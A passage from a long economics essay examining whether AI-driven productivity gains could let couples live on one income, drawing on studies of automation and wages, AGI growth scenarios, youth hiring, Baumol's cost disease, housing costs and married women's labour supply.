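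Other studies find less harm. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite work by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020) finds no harm to total local employment. It estimates a negative effect on manufacturing jobs, but one that is weak or absent after allowing for trade and computers. Italians who already had factory jobs tended to keep them, while newcomers to the workforce went into industries with fewer robots. *From immigrants to robots*, a study of mostly manufacturing industries, estimates that one robot lowers an industry's employment and wages about as much as two to three extra workers would. But it concludes that robots spread too slowly from 1996 to 2016 to have a major effect on either.

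Automation seems to have mattered more for who earns what. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over. Wages fell behind for groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries. They estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Unions also weakened and imports grew in many of the same industries, so the share is hard to determine. Even the lower figure would mean that automation helped open the gap between average and typical pay, which matters to a family that depends on one ordinary wage.

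### When new technology raises average pay

In the worked example, pay ended up higher than it started. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that this will usually happen in the long run, whatever kind of work the new technology does. In an economy that makes one good:

total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

New technology lets the same workers and machines produce more. If firms compete and the interest rate stays the same, each machine earns no more for its owner than before, so the gain goes to workers. Owners may end up with many more machines, though, so their total income can still grow faster than wages, and labour's share of income can fall even as pay rises.

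With many goods and many kinds of worker, average pay still rises provided that machines and buildings don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data they have become cheaper. Even if that condition fails, at least one group of workers must gain. The result depends on several other assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The interest rate stays constant | Owners of capital take more of the gain |
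| Firms compete, or their mark-ups don't rise | Firms keep the savings as profit |
| Labour is the only input in fixed supply | Owners of land or rare minerals take the gain |
| Robots can't do everything that people do | Labour stops being scarce |

Caselli and Manning are right that many gloomy forecasts count the jobs machines destroy but leave out what customers do with the money they save. But their theorem compares an economy before a new technology with the same economy after it has fully adjusted, so it leaves out losses along the way, such as the 15% fall in pay in the second row of the earlier table. It also concerns the average, and they accept that a majority of workers could lose. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, since no occupation's pay could then fall behind for long. Such free movement is plausible for people choosing a first career, but much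 less so for a 50-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage.

### If AI can do nearly all work

AI threatens the last assumption in the table. Economists have begun to model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into small steps and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder steps. The steps depend on one another, so those that only people can do limit total output, and the scarcity of workers to do them keeps wages high.

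The machines for newly automated tasks take time and savings to build. If automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for the work that is left. Some have to do work that a machine could do just as well, and pay falls to the cost of using a machine for that work.

If there are always harder tasks left for people, pay depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formulas give the following long-run growth rates:

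| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Growth in pay per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Pay collapses, then stagnates |

The pattern in the table is more informative than the exact numbers, and nobody should expect pay to grow 18% a year. Up to a point, faster automation raises pay faster, because it relieves bottlenecks and there is enough investment to keep up. Past that point, any further increase in speed reduces what workers earn. Bezos's prediction fits the upper half of the table, but a boom fast enough to let couples live on one paycheck within a few years could also push the economy into the lower half.

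If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and pay collapses however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the 20-year case, pay rises slightly, then collapses before automation is complete. In the five-year case, it collapses after about three years. With their parameter values, pay ends up at a little over a third of its starting level, while output eventually grows 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Pay also collapses, but starts to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

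A scarce input makes this worse. If land or minerals account for 10% of output, pay peaks after about ten years even when only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and by year 25 labour is no longer scarce. Society could also choose to reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh suggest judges and priests as examples, and find that enough such jobs would keep pay growing.

They doubt that new kinds of job will protect workers. Writing instructions for AI is a new occupation, but it consists of reading, judging and deciding what to try next, which people did long before AI. A machine that can do every step of the old jobs can do the new ones too. This seems a strong objection to relying on reinstatement once AI is fully general, though it is weak while machines still fail at some steps.

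Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less gloomy about the level of pay. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Because computing is never free, pay levels off at the value of the computing needed to replace a worker. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but firms would switch to AI if pay for that work rose above the same limit. National income keeps growing, so labour's share of it falls towards zero.

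Yet Restrepo concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Korinek and Suh's workers can't do this so easily, because they already depend on machines. Anyone who left the AI economy would have to pay the market rate for equipment, and in Korinek and Suh's calibration the return on capital roughly triples. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, but expects AI to make more land and energy available.

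That conclusion depends heavily on the supply of land and energy. Even Restrepo's version has mixed results for a single earner. Total pay rises, but people whose skills take little computing to copy may earn less than before. If progress in software sets the pace of automation, pay for a given skill can drop suddenly when AI can do the last task that requires it. Once pay has levelled off, further growth helps a family only if it owns capital or receives transfers.

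### More code, but not as much more software

Today's AI is far from able to do all work, and how much of a job it can do depends on the job's mix of tasks. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and was a junior member of its staff in the 1990s. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95% of that junior job, which was mostly analysis and drafting. It could not replace the chair, who spends the day in meetings, briefings and testimony. He thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what a staff of 35 did. This illustrates displacement well, although it is one expert's judgement of one unusual office.

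Software is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests the extra work wasn't junk. But developers under orders to double their output can also propose more changes by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the study is weaker evidence of how much the firm's output of useful software grew.

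MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The task model can explain the smaller rise in releases. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest takes as long as before, writing it 2.8 times as fast produces 30% more releases. Even instant coding would produce only 56% more, so larger gains would require AI to speed up testing, design and decisions as well. The weak downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since extra software adds little to living standards if few people want it.

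National statistics do not yet show a boom as large as Bezos's claim requires. Productivity growth in the year to mid-2026 was close to the average since 1950, and the faster pace of the third quarter may not last. The figures also reflect every cause of growth, including new equipment and changes in which firms are hiring, so they can't show how much AI contributed.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

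The most detailed evidence on jobs is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms they can follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

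Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4%. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and less because of dismissals and resignations. Base pay has not changed in the same way. Employment fell mostly where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it as a helper. This pattern is the best reason to suspect that AI contributed to the gap, since a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

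The evidence for an effect of AI is still circumstantial. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the original findings to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they report that it shrinks when they allow for differences in education, that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern. Their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

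Researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. That comparison can rule out a slowdown that hit all young people equally, but not one that hit office work for reasons other than AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must account for part of the decline there.

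A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap again comes from people whom firms never hired. The report names AI only as a possible cause, since comparing employment with a trend can't show why it fell short. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would later have fallen below the trend even without AI.

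The Italian robot study found something similar, with incumbents keeping their jobs while newcomers went elsewhere. Early experiments suggested a better outcome for beginners. In 2023, Michigan Public's *What if AI could rebuild the middle class?* described two studies in which AI helped less skilled customer-service staff and writers the most. The economist David Autor hoped that AI would let people without elite training do more valuable work. Both findings can be true, because AI may make a beginner much better at the job and still leave a firm with less reason to hire one if an experienced colleague can give the same work to AI.

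### A labour shortage or 20% unemployment?

Dario Amodei expects that to go much further. In May 2025, according to Murray-Sterzel, Amodei said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. This sounds like a forecast of mass layoffs, but a hiring slump would be enough. If the number of people in the workforce is stable, unemployment settles at:

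unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Each month, a share s of workers become unemployed and a share f of the unemployed find a job. If s is 1.5% and f is 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If s stays the same but f drops to 13.5%, unemployment reaches 10%, and if f drops to 6%, it reaches 20%.

Weak hiring of beginners is what we would expect to see early on if Amodei is right, but the effect is much smaller than he predicted. In an American labour force of about 170 million, the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would raise the unemployment rate by only 0.9 points, even if each meant one more unemployed person. Many of the people who would have held those jobs have presumably found other work, given how many jobs the rest of the economy added. For his forecast to come true by 2030, either AI has to affect experienced workers too, or displaced office workers have to stop finding jobs elsewhere.

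Bezos's forecast implies almost the opposite, that employers who can't find staff will lower their requirements, hire and train beginners, and bid up pay. At present, firms are hiring fewer beginners in the jobs where AI is most useful, and base pay in those jobs shows no sign of being bid up. Across American businesses, pay has lately risen little faster than inflation. Bezos could reply that AI has not yet made people rich enough to leave their jobs, or made enough new inventions feasible. That may be so, but he gave no date, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his forecast.

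Demographic change could still cause a labour shortage. Autor pointed out in 2023 that Americans were ageing and having few children, and the population was growing more slowly than ever before. He was not worried about running out of work, since older people need care. If AI is slow to learn hands-on work, carers and electricians could be scarce while junior analysts can't find jobs. An electrician might then be able to support a family on one paycheck, while most couples still could not.

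Vacancies would normally help settle the dispute, because a shortage of workers means many open jobs for each unemployed person. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. A rise in advertised vacancies could therefore look like Bezos's shortage while hiring stayed weak. Starting pay in office jobs that AI can do would be a better indicator, because firms would have to raise it if they were short of workers but not if AI were doing the work.

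## Whether housing and care costs would absorb the gains

If carers and electricians become scarce, their pay will rise, and everyone else will pay more for care and repairs. Bezos expects AI to make food and construction cheaper, but families also spend much of their money on land and other people's time, and neither gets cheaper just because factories and offices become more productive.

### Baumol's cost disease

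In 1967, the economist William Baumol explained why services can become more expensive as other industries automate, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose factory and nursery workers both earn $20 an hour. A factory worker makes two toys an hour, so each toy costs $10 in wages. A nursery worker looks after four children, so an hour of care costs $5 per child. New machines then double the number of toys a worker makes, and factory pay doubles to $40 an hour. Each toy still costs $10 in wages. The nursery must also pay $40 or lose its staff, but each worker still looks after four children, so an hour of care now costs $10 per child.

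Parents whose own pay has doubled in the boom still work 15 minutes to pay for an hour of care, but they now work 15 minutes instead of 30 to buy a toy. Parents whose pay has risen only to $30 an hour are worse off, because they now work 20 minutes for an hour of care.

*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* argues that Baumol's model still explains why prices in health, education and the arts tend to rise faster than those of material goods. Econlib's *Baumol's Cost Disease Comes to Britain* gives an example from 2024, when pay review bodies told the new Labour government to raise the pay of millions of public-sector workers by 5.5% without requiring them to become more productive.

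Winship and Horpedahl list American price increases by category from 1985 to 2019, when the median full-time worker's pay rose 167%. Dividing one by the other shows how much longer that worker had to work for the same item:

| Item | Rise in price | Change in hours of work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39% | −48% |
| Food at home | 108% | −22% |
| Housing, owners (estimated rent) | 177% | +4% |
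| Housing, tenants | 198% | +12% |
| Health care | 222% | +21% |

College became even less affordable. Winship and Horpedahl estimate that its cost rose 401% from 1985 to 2022 while full-time pay rose 208%, so paying for it took 63% more work.

If the cost disease were the only cause, a service with no productivity growth would take about as much work to buy as before, so its figure in the last column would be near zero. The cost disease can therefore explain why health care and college did not get cheaper, but not why they now take more work to buy. Doctors and professors may have had larger raises than the median worker, and hospitals and colleges may have had little competition. Price indexes may also overstate the increase by missing some improvements in treatment.

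Childcare costs are still rising. CBS News' *Childcare costs are rising faster than rent, straining U.S. family budgets* reported in October 2026 that a growing share of families pay more than $2,000 a month. At $2,000 a month, childcare costs $24,000 a year, or 39% of what the median woman with a full-time job earns before tax. Mitchell (2026), in *Childcare costs continue to rise. Can anyone afford to keep up?*, reports that parents struggle to find affordable care that covers their working hours.

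Expensive childcare makes a second job easier to give up. According to Brookings' *As childcare costs skyrocket, states need a new approach*, affordable care can draw more parents into paid work. If AI made nurseries much cheaper, more couples might decide to have two earners.

### A ceiling on the savings

Let s be the share of a family's basket that machines can't make cheaper, and suppose an hour's pay comes to buy k times as much of everything else. Measured in hours of work, the basket then costs this fraction of what it used to:

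s + (1 − s)/k

The second term shrinks as machines improve, but the first does not, so the cost can never fall below s. For the couple earning 60 and 40 to live on the first partner's pay, the fraction has to reach 0.6. The table shows the k this requires, and how long it takes if pay grows by 2% or 5% a year relative to the prices of the things machines can make:

| Share that machines can't make cheaper (s) | k needed | Years at 2% | Years at 5% |
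|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 35 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 43 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 55 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 81 | 33 |
| 0.6 | No k is enough | Never | Never |

Small differences in s matter more as s approaches 0.6. When s is 0.5, the couple needs a fivefold gain, which is more than the United States has achieved since 1950.

Housing and health care made up nearly 40% of American consumer spending in 2019, up from less than 30% in 1985, according to Winship and Horpedahl. Machines can make some of that cheaper, such as drugs, scanners and bricks, but families also pay for teachers, hairdressers and plumbers. For many families, 0.3 or 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for s. The couple would then wait 43 to 55 years at ordinary growth instead of 26, so these costs would absorb much but not all of the gain. With an s of 0.4, they would take up two-thirds of the family's budget by the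 end, because everything else would have become so cheap.

### Machines that teach and care

The think tank RethinkX replies that AI will do the work that has kept services expensive. In *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?*, it expects prices to fall for everything except things like prime land, status goods and services that people value because a human provides them. Even partial automation could help a lot. If s were 0.6 and machines took over a third of the work behind it, s would fall to 0.4. A couple that could never have lived on one paycheck could then do so with a threefold gain.

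Economists disagree about how long hard-to-automate work will limit economic growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models by Charles Jones and others in which such work limits growth, and one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth could accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) compares two effects. The first is the Baumol effect, in which tasks that machines already do take up a smaller share of total spending as machines get better at them. The second is that machines take over work that had been expensive as they learn new tasks. In the model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, machines learn fast enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

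In that case s keeps shrinking, but so does labour's share of income. Care stays expensive because it needs people's time, which is also why carers can earn a living from it. An AI that could replace them would make other families' baskets cheaper but cut the pay of one of the largest groups of workers. The gain for a single-earner couple would depend on whether the earner was a carer.

So far, AI has mostly helped with the parts of these jobs done on a screen. It drafts doctors' notes and tutors pupils, but it doesn't change nappies or lift patients out of bed. If paperwork takes a fifth of a nurse's shift and AI does all of it, the nurse can care for 25% more patients, and the nursing cost of each falls by 20%, but that saving comes only once. A day-care centre might not save even that much, since many American states require one adult for every four babies, however little paperwork there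 is.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that most American job growth over the next decade will come from health care and social assistance, according to Haver Analytics. Such projections could fail to anticipate a sudden improvement in robots. But medicine has adopted new technology for decades without becoming cheaper for the median worker, partly because new treatments add costs.

### Houses near good schools

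Land differs from care because nobody can produce more of it in a particular place, however productive workers become. Its price depends on how many homes the area allows and how much other buyers can pay. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional good" for things whose value depends on having more or better than others, such as a house near the best school. If every family became twice as rich, they could all have a better kitchen, but no more of them could live near that school.

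Robert Frank and Philip Cook applied this idea to second incomes in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). Suppose a town has a fixed number of houses, and richer families get better ones. When some wives take jobs, their families move to better houses, and families that still have one earner move to worse ones although their pay hasn't changed. If every wife takes a job, every family may end up in its original house at a higher price.

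Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, and her daughter Amelia Warren Tyagi made this argument famous in *The Two-Income Trap* (2003). Their article *What's hurting the middle class* (2005) reports that the typical two-income family earned nearly 75% more than its one-income parents had but, after inflation, spent 21% less on clothing, 22% less on food and 44% less on major appliances. Mortgage costs rose 69%, while the median owner-occupied home grew only from 5.7 rooms to 6.1. Warren and Tyagi conclude that parents were paying for location, mainly to get their children into good public schools.

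These figures imply that a mortgage took about the same share of two incomes as it once took of one. A family that still had one income, with no real raise, would have had to spend a share 69% larger than before on the mortgage. This fits the bidding argument well, but it would also fit if families simply preferred to spend a fixed share of their income on housing.

Warren and Tyagi report that near Boston, a school with test scores 5% higher added almost $4,000 to the price of a nearby home. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) cites figures from their book showing that from 1984 to 2001, the median home value rose 78% for couples with children but only 26% for childless couples. The review finds the Boston figure less persuasive, because if it held for larger differences, a school with scores 50% higher would add only $40,000 to the price of a $200,000 or $300,000 house.

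In the book's own budget, extra housing costs also absorb only 13% of the second income. Of the $30,000 that the second earner adds, $13,000 goes to extra tax, $5,000 to education, $4,000 each to childcare and housing, $3,000 to a second car and $1,000 to health insurance. Tax, childcare and the car together absorb two-thirds, and the family pays most of that because it has a second job.

It is also unclear what parents are bidding for. *Caught in the Trap*, a review of the book, suggests that some middle-class parents use "good and safe" to mean an area with few or no minority residents. If so, improving schools elsewhere would do less to end the bidding than Warren and Tyagi hope.

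### Do second incomes raise house prices?

Couples can bid for a home with two incomes only if banks lend against both. Until the 1970s, American lenders commonly discounted a wife's pay when a couple applied for a mortgage. Bartscher (2020) finds that after Congress banned this practice in 1974, couples with working wives borrowed more and became more likely to own a home. This shows that second incomes helped couples buy homes, but not how much they raised prices.

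Across American metropolitan areas in 2000, each extra percentage point of married women in the labour force went with a median home value about $2,000 higher, according to *House prices and female labor force participation* (Johnson, 2014). A strong local economy could raise both, so Johnson tries to isolate the effect of wives' work by using the share of local men who served in the Second World War, as Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle did in their study of wages.

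With this method, Johnson finds no statistically significant effect on house prices, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether there is one. It is compatible both with no effect and with one so large that six more working wives in every hundred would raise prices by a standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between one metropolitan area and the average.

Johnson finds clearer evidence against the opposite claim, that expensive houses force wives to take jobs. Water, steep slopes and national borders limit building for reasons unrelated to wives' careers. In areas where these barriers make houses more expensive, wives are no more likely to work. The main estimates are consistent with an increase of at most half a percentage point in the share of wives who work for a one-standard-deviation increase in house prices.

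Salari and Javid (2019), in *How does female labor force participation impact on housing values?*, find that women's employment had a strong positive effect on housing values across American states from 2005 to 2013. A housing crash and a deep recession hit jobs and house prices in the same states during that period, which makes it hard to infer cause. Rouwendal and van der Straaten (2003), in *Dual Earners, Urban Labor Markets and Housing Demand*, think high-earning couples in the Netherlands probably outbid other households for attractive locations. Second incomes could raise prices this way in a few neighbourhoods without raising them much overall.

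In *Buying In*, Goldstein and Hastings (2019) test whether competition for schools drove up housing costs between 1999 and 2011. They match families' moves and spending to the test scores of local primary schools. Parents paid more than childless households for the same improvement in schools, as Warren and Tyagi would expect. But the premium for living near a top school did not grow. In very unequal areas, prices from 1999 to 2006 rose 64% near the best schools and 86% near schools ranked below the middle.

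Even in a relatively unequal area, parents who moved from a middling school's zone to that of a school in the top fifth spent less than 5% more on housing. Such moves explain little of the rise in parents' average housing spending, which was more than 27% over the whole period. But most wives had already entered the workforce by 1999, and parents may have competed harder for homes near good schools in the 1970s and 1980s. That competition is probably real, but it is a smaller problem for a family than being unable to afford even ordinary neighbourhoods.

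### How much building limits matter

The evidence linking scarce land to higher prices is firmer. In Johnson's data, prices are about 0.2 standard deviations higher when an extra ten percentage points of the land near the city centre is under water or across a border. Some of that difference may arise because people like living by the sea. Salari and Javid also find lower home values where there are more homes per person.

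*Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) describes the usual argument that limits on building drive up house prices. According to this argument, rising incomes lead to more homes in cities where building is easy and higher prices where it is hard. From 2000 to 2020, real house prices rose about 50% in the metropolitan areas where building is hardest by a standard measure, and 10% where it is easiest.

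Louie and colleagues then show that this comparison may mislead, because places such as coastal California restrict building but also attract many buyers. Among cities with similar income growth, the limits seem to matter much less. An extra percentage point of growth in a city's total income went with about half a point of extra growth in house prices, whether building was easy or hard. The number of homes also grew at similar rates. The results held for four measures of building limits, and the researchers conclude that relaxing the rules may do little for affordability.

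The housing researcher Salim Furth objects that a city's total income depends on how many people it has room for. Louie and colleagues reject this in their *Response to Furth (2025)*, and their main paper finds the same pattern with income per person. Furth also points out that prices still rose more on average in the restricted cities. Louie and colleagues attribute that gap to better amenities and to quality that price indexes miss, which is possible but harder to show.

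They don't deny that more homes would lower prices. Their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says their doubts concern the measured differences between cities, and gives much cheaper construction as an example of a change that would matter. If they are right, robots that build houses might help families more than the ten-second permits Bezos wants. The evidence that scarce homes raise prices is stronger than the evidence that second incomes do, but zoning's role is less certain than Bezos assumes.

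### If every earner's pay doubled

Suppose the couple earning 60 and 40 spends 30 on rent and 70 on everything else. Every earner's pay then doubles, other prices stay the same, and nobody builds any homes. Families continue to spend 30% of their income on housing, an assumption that Louie and colleagues also use in one version of their model. Rent is then:

rent per home = 0.3 × total income / number of homes

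If every couple keeps both jobs, total income doubles and so does rent. Nobody gets a better home, and landlords collect the extra money. The table shows what happens to a couple that tries to live on the first partner's new pay of 120:

| What everyone else does | Rent for the same home | Left for everything else (70 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Other couples keep both jobs, no new homes | 60 | 60 |
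| Every couple gives up the second job, no new homes | 36 | 84 |
| Other couples keep both jobs, builders add homes | 42 | 78 |

In the first row, the couple falls short even though its main earner's pay has doubled. A 67% raise would have been enough if rent had stayed fixed, but because rent rises with everyone's pay, the main earner needs a 133% raise.

The last row assumes that the number of homes rises by the same percentage as rents, which is close to what Louie and colleagues estimate for American cities. Rents and the number of homes each rise 41%, and one paycheck is enough. A comparison between cities may not show how much building a national boom would bring, because builders everywhere would compete for the same workers and materials. But even moderate building could determine whether the couple can give up one job.

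Couples who owned their homes outright would avoid the higher rent in every case, so the first row mainly describes young couples. These couples could live on one paycheck if they all gave up the second job at once, as in the second row. But any couple that then went back to two jobs would have 200 to spend, compared with its neighbours' 120, and could outbid them for the house near the best school.

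## Whether couples would use higher pay to give up a job

Competition for houses gives couples one reason to keep both jobs. Even if houses were plentiful, some couples would want two incomes or two careers. Bezos expects one partner to stop working once the family can afford it, but higher pay also means the family gives up more income when that partner stops.

### A raise for one partner or for both

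Higher pay has two opposing effects on how much people work. They can afford to work less (the income effect), but each hour they take off costs them more (the substitution effect). If only one partner gets a raise, the couple can more easily afford for the other to stay home, and the other's job pays no more than before. If both partners get raises, staying home means giving up a bigger paycheck.

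The table applies this to the couple earning 60 and 40:

| Change in pay | Income with one job | Income with two | What the second job adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 67% |
| First partner's pay doubles | 120 | 160 | 33% |
| Second partner's pay doubles | 60 | 140 | 133% |
| Both partners' pay doubles | 120 | 200 | 67% |

Suppose the couple would give up the second job if it added less than 50% to their income. They would give it up if only the first partner's pay doubled, but keep it if both partners' pay doubled. A productivity boom that raises pay in general would put most couples in the last row.

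Other couples have a target. If 100 buys everything they want, they will give up the second job once the first partner earns 100, whatever the second partner could earn. Bezos's prediction fits these couples well. Economists often describe the range between the two cases with a single number, γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If everyone's pay is multiplied by k, the benefit of the second job is multiplied by

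k^(1 − γ)

If everyone's pay doubles and γ is 1, the benefit of a second job stays the same, as it does for the couple with the 50% rule. If γ is 2, the benefit halves, and some couples will decide that a partner's time at home is worth more than the second job. If γ is 0.5, the benefit rises by 41%, and more couples will want two jobs. Theory allows all three outcomes, so we have to look at how people behave to find out which is right.

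### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes in effect assumed a high γ. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", he predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high a century later, and that people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought people's absolute needs had a limit. He conceded that the desire to be better off than others might be limitless, but he didn't expect it to keep everyone at work.

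Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown about as much as Keynes predicted, but the full-time American week has stayed near 40 hours since the 1940s. Private-sector jobs, including part-time ones, average about 34. Work does take up less of a lifetime now, because people study for longer and spend more years in retirement, but most of that free time comes before they have children or after the children have left home.

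Couples moved further from his forecast than individual workers did. *Wage Inequality and Family Labor Supply* (Juhn and Murphy, 1997) reports that American husbands of prime working age had a job for an average of 95% of the year in 1969, and their wives for 39%. By 1989 the averages were 93% for husbands and 66% for wives, so couples together worked 19% more weeks. Their average combined earnings rose from about $27,000 to $34,000 in 1982 dollars, and $5,000 of the increase came from wives.

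Those two decades are a weak test of what couples do with a large raise, because earnings per week of work rose only about 6%. The 1960s are a better test, because husbands' earnings rose 32% over the decade. The share of the year in which wives had a job still rose by 12 percentage points.

### Did wives take jobs because their husbands' pay fell?

Many people believe that wives went to work because their families needed the money. The sociologist Dan Carlson told Deseret News that one earner now struggles to provide a middle-class life, and that mothers work for pay "to keep up". If wives took jobs because their husbands' pay stagnated, some might quit if that pay grew rapidly.

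Juhn and Murphy tested this explanation with surveys of more than 50,000 couples in each period. They sorted the couples by the husband's hourly wage and asked which wives had entered work fastest. They also predicted how fast each group should have entered after 1969, given its pace in the 1960s and the later slowdown in husbands' earnings. The table gives the rise in wives' employment rate per decade, in percentage points:

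| Husband's hourly wage | 1959–69 | 1969–89 | Predicted for 1969–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 11.7 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Middle fifth | 12.8 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Highest fifth | 11.0 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| All | 11.9 | 13.3 | 13.8 |

The idea that wives took jobs because their husbands' pay fell fails for the couples it should fit best, though it comes close for all couples together, which helps explain its popularity. Men in the lowest fifth earned 42% more by the end of the 1960s, then lost nearly 30% over the next two decades, but their wives entered work more slowly after the loss than before it. Wives of the best-paid men entered work fastest, even though wages in the top tenth had risen 15%.

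The wives' own pay fits the pattern better. Among wives with jobs, those married to men in the top tenth gained 38% in hourly pay, compared with 21% for those married to men in the bottom tenth. Still, Juhn and Murphy estimate that rising pay for women explains at most 7% of the increase in wives' employment, so most of it remains unexplained. They also can't rule out that hardship pushed wives to seek work. Demand for low-skilled workers was falling, so some wives of badly paid men may have looked for jobs without finding any. Middle-income couples may also have felt forced to keep up with neighbours who had two incomes.

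### How wives respond to their husbands' pay

Economists summarise such responses with elasticities, the percentage change in hours for a 1% change in pay:

change in wife's hours = own elasticity × change in her pay + cross elasticity × change in his pay

*Changes in the Labor Supply Behavior of Married Women* (Blau and Kahn, 2006) cites two surveys of older research, which give a median elasticity of wives' work of 0.78 with respect to their own pay and −0.08 with respect to their husbands' pay. A later study of wives with jobs found a much stronger response to husbands' pay, of −0.4 to −0.5. If both partners got a 10% raise, the wife would work about 7% more using the two medians, or about 3% more if the response to her husband's pay were −0.5 instead.

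A raise for the husband alone reduces his wife's work, but by less than Bezos's prediction requires. If he gets a 67% raise, enough to replace a second income, her hours fall by 4% with the median elasticity and 23% with the strongest. Even if that reduction came entirely from wives quitting, more than three-quarters of wives would keep their jobs. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply the estimates to a raise much larger than those economists usually observe.

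Wives' work also became less sensitive to pay between 1980 and 2000. Blau and Kahn find that its response to husbands' wages weakened by 38% to 47%, and its response to wives' own wages by 50% to 56%. NBER's *Changing Work Behavior of Married Women* puts the elasticity of wives' work to their own wages at 0.8 to 0.9 in 1980 and 0.4 in 2000, still well above the 0 to 0.1 for husbands. Blau and Kahn's results held when they accounted for changes in who married and when they looked separately at mothers of small children.

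Blau and Kahn draw on Goldin's explanation. Around 1900, wives had few good jobs open to them and faced a stigma if they took one, so most worked only if their husbands earned too little. As the stigma faded, more wives responded to what they could earn themselves. Later, as divorce became common and jobs turned into careers, wives' decisions came to depend less on their own or their husbands' current pay. In *The Evolution of the Wage Elasticity of Labor Supply over Time*, Elder, Haider and Orr (2025) find that the response to one's own wage rose slightly between 2000 and 2020, so the decline has at least stopped. But a husband's raise is probably still less likely to lead his wife to give up her job today than in 1980.

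The best evidence for Bezos's side comes from families with high-earning husbands. The share of American wives in the labour force all year rose from 38% in 1975 to 60% in 1996, then stopped rising. *Slowing Women's Labor Force Participation* (Albanesi and Prados, 2022) shows that the slowdown was sharpest among women with highly educated, high-earning husbands, whose pay was growing very quickly. In the paper's model, couples choose both partners' hours, and each partner's pay depends on past experience. When pay for college-educated men rises in the model as it did in the 1990s, this accounts for more than half of the shortfall in wives' participation from 1995 to 2005, and more than two-thirds of the shortfall among college-educated wives.

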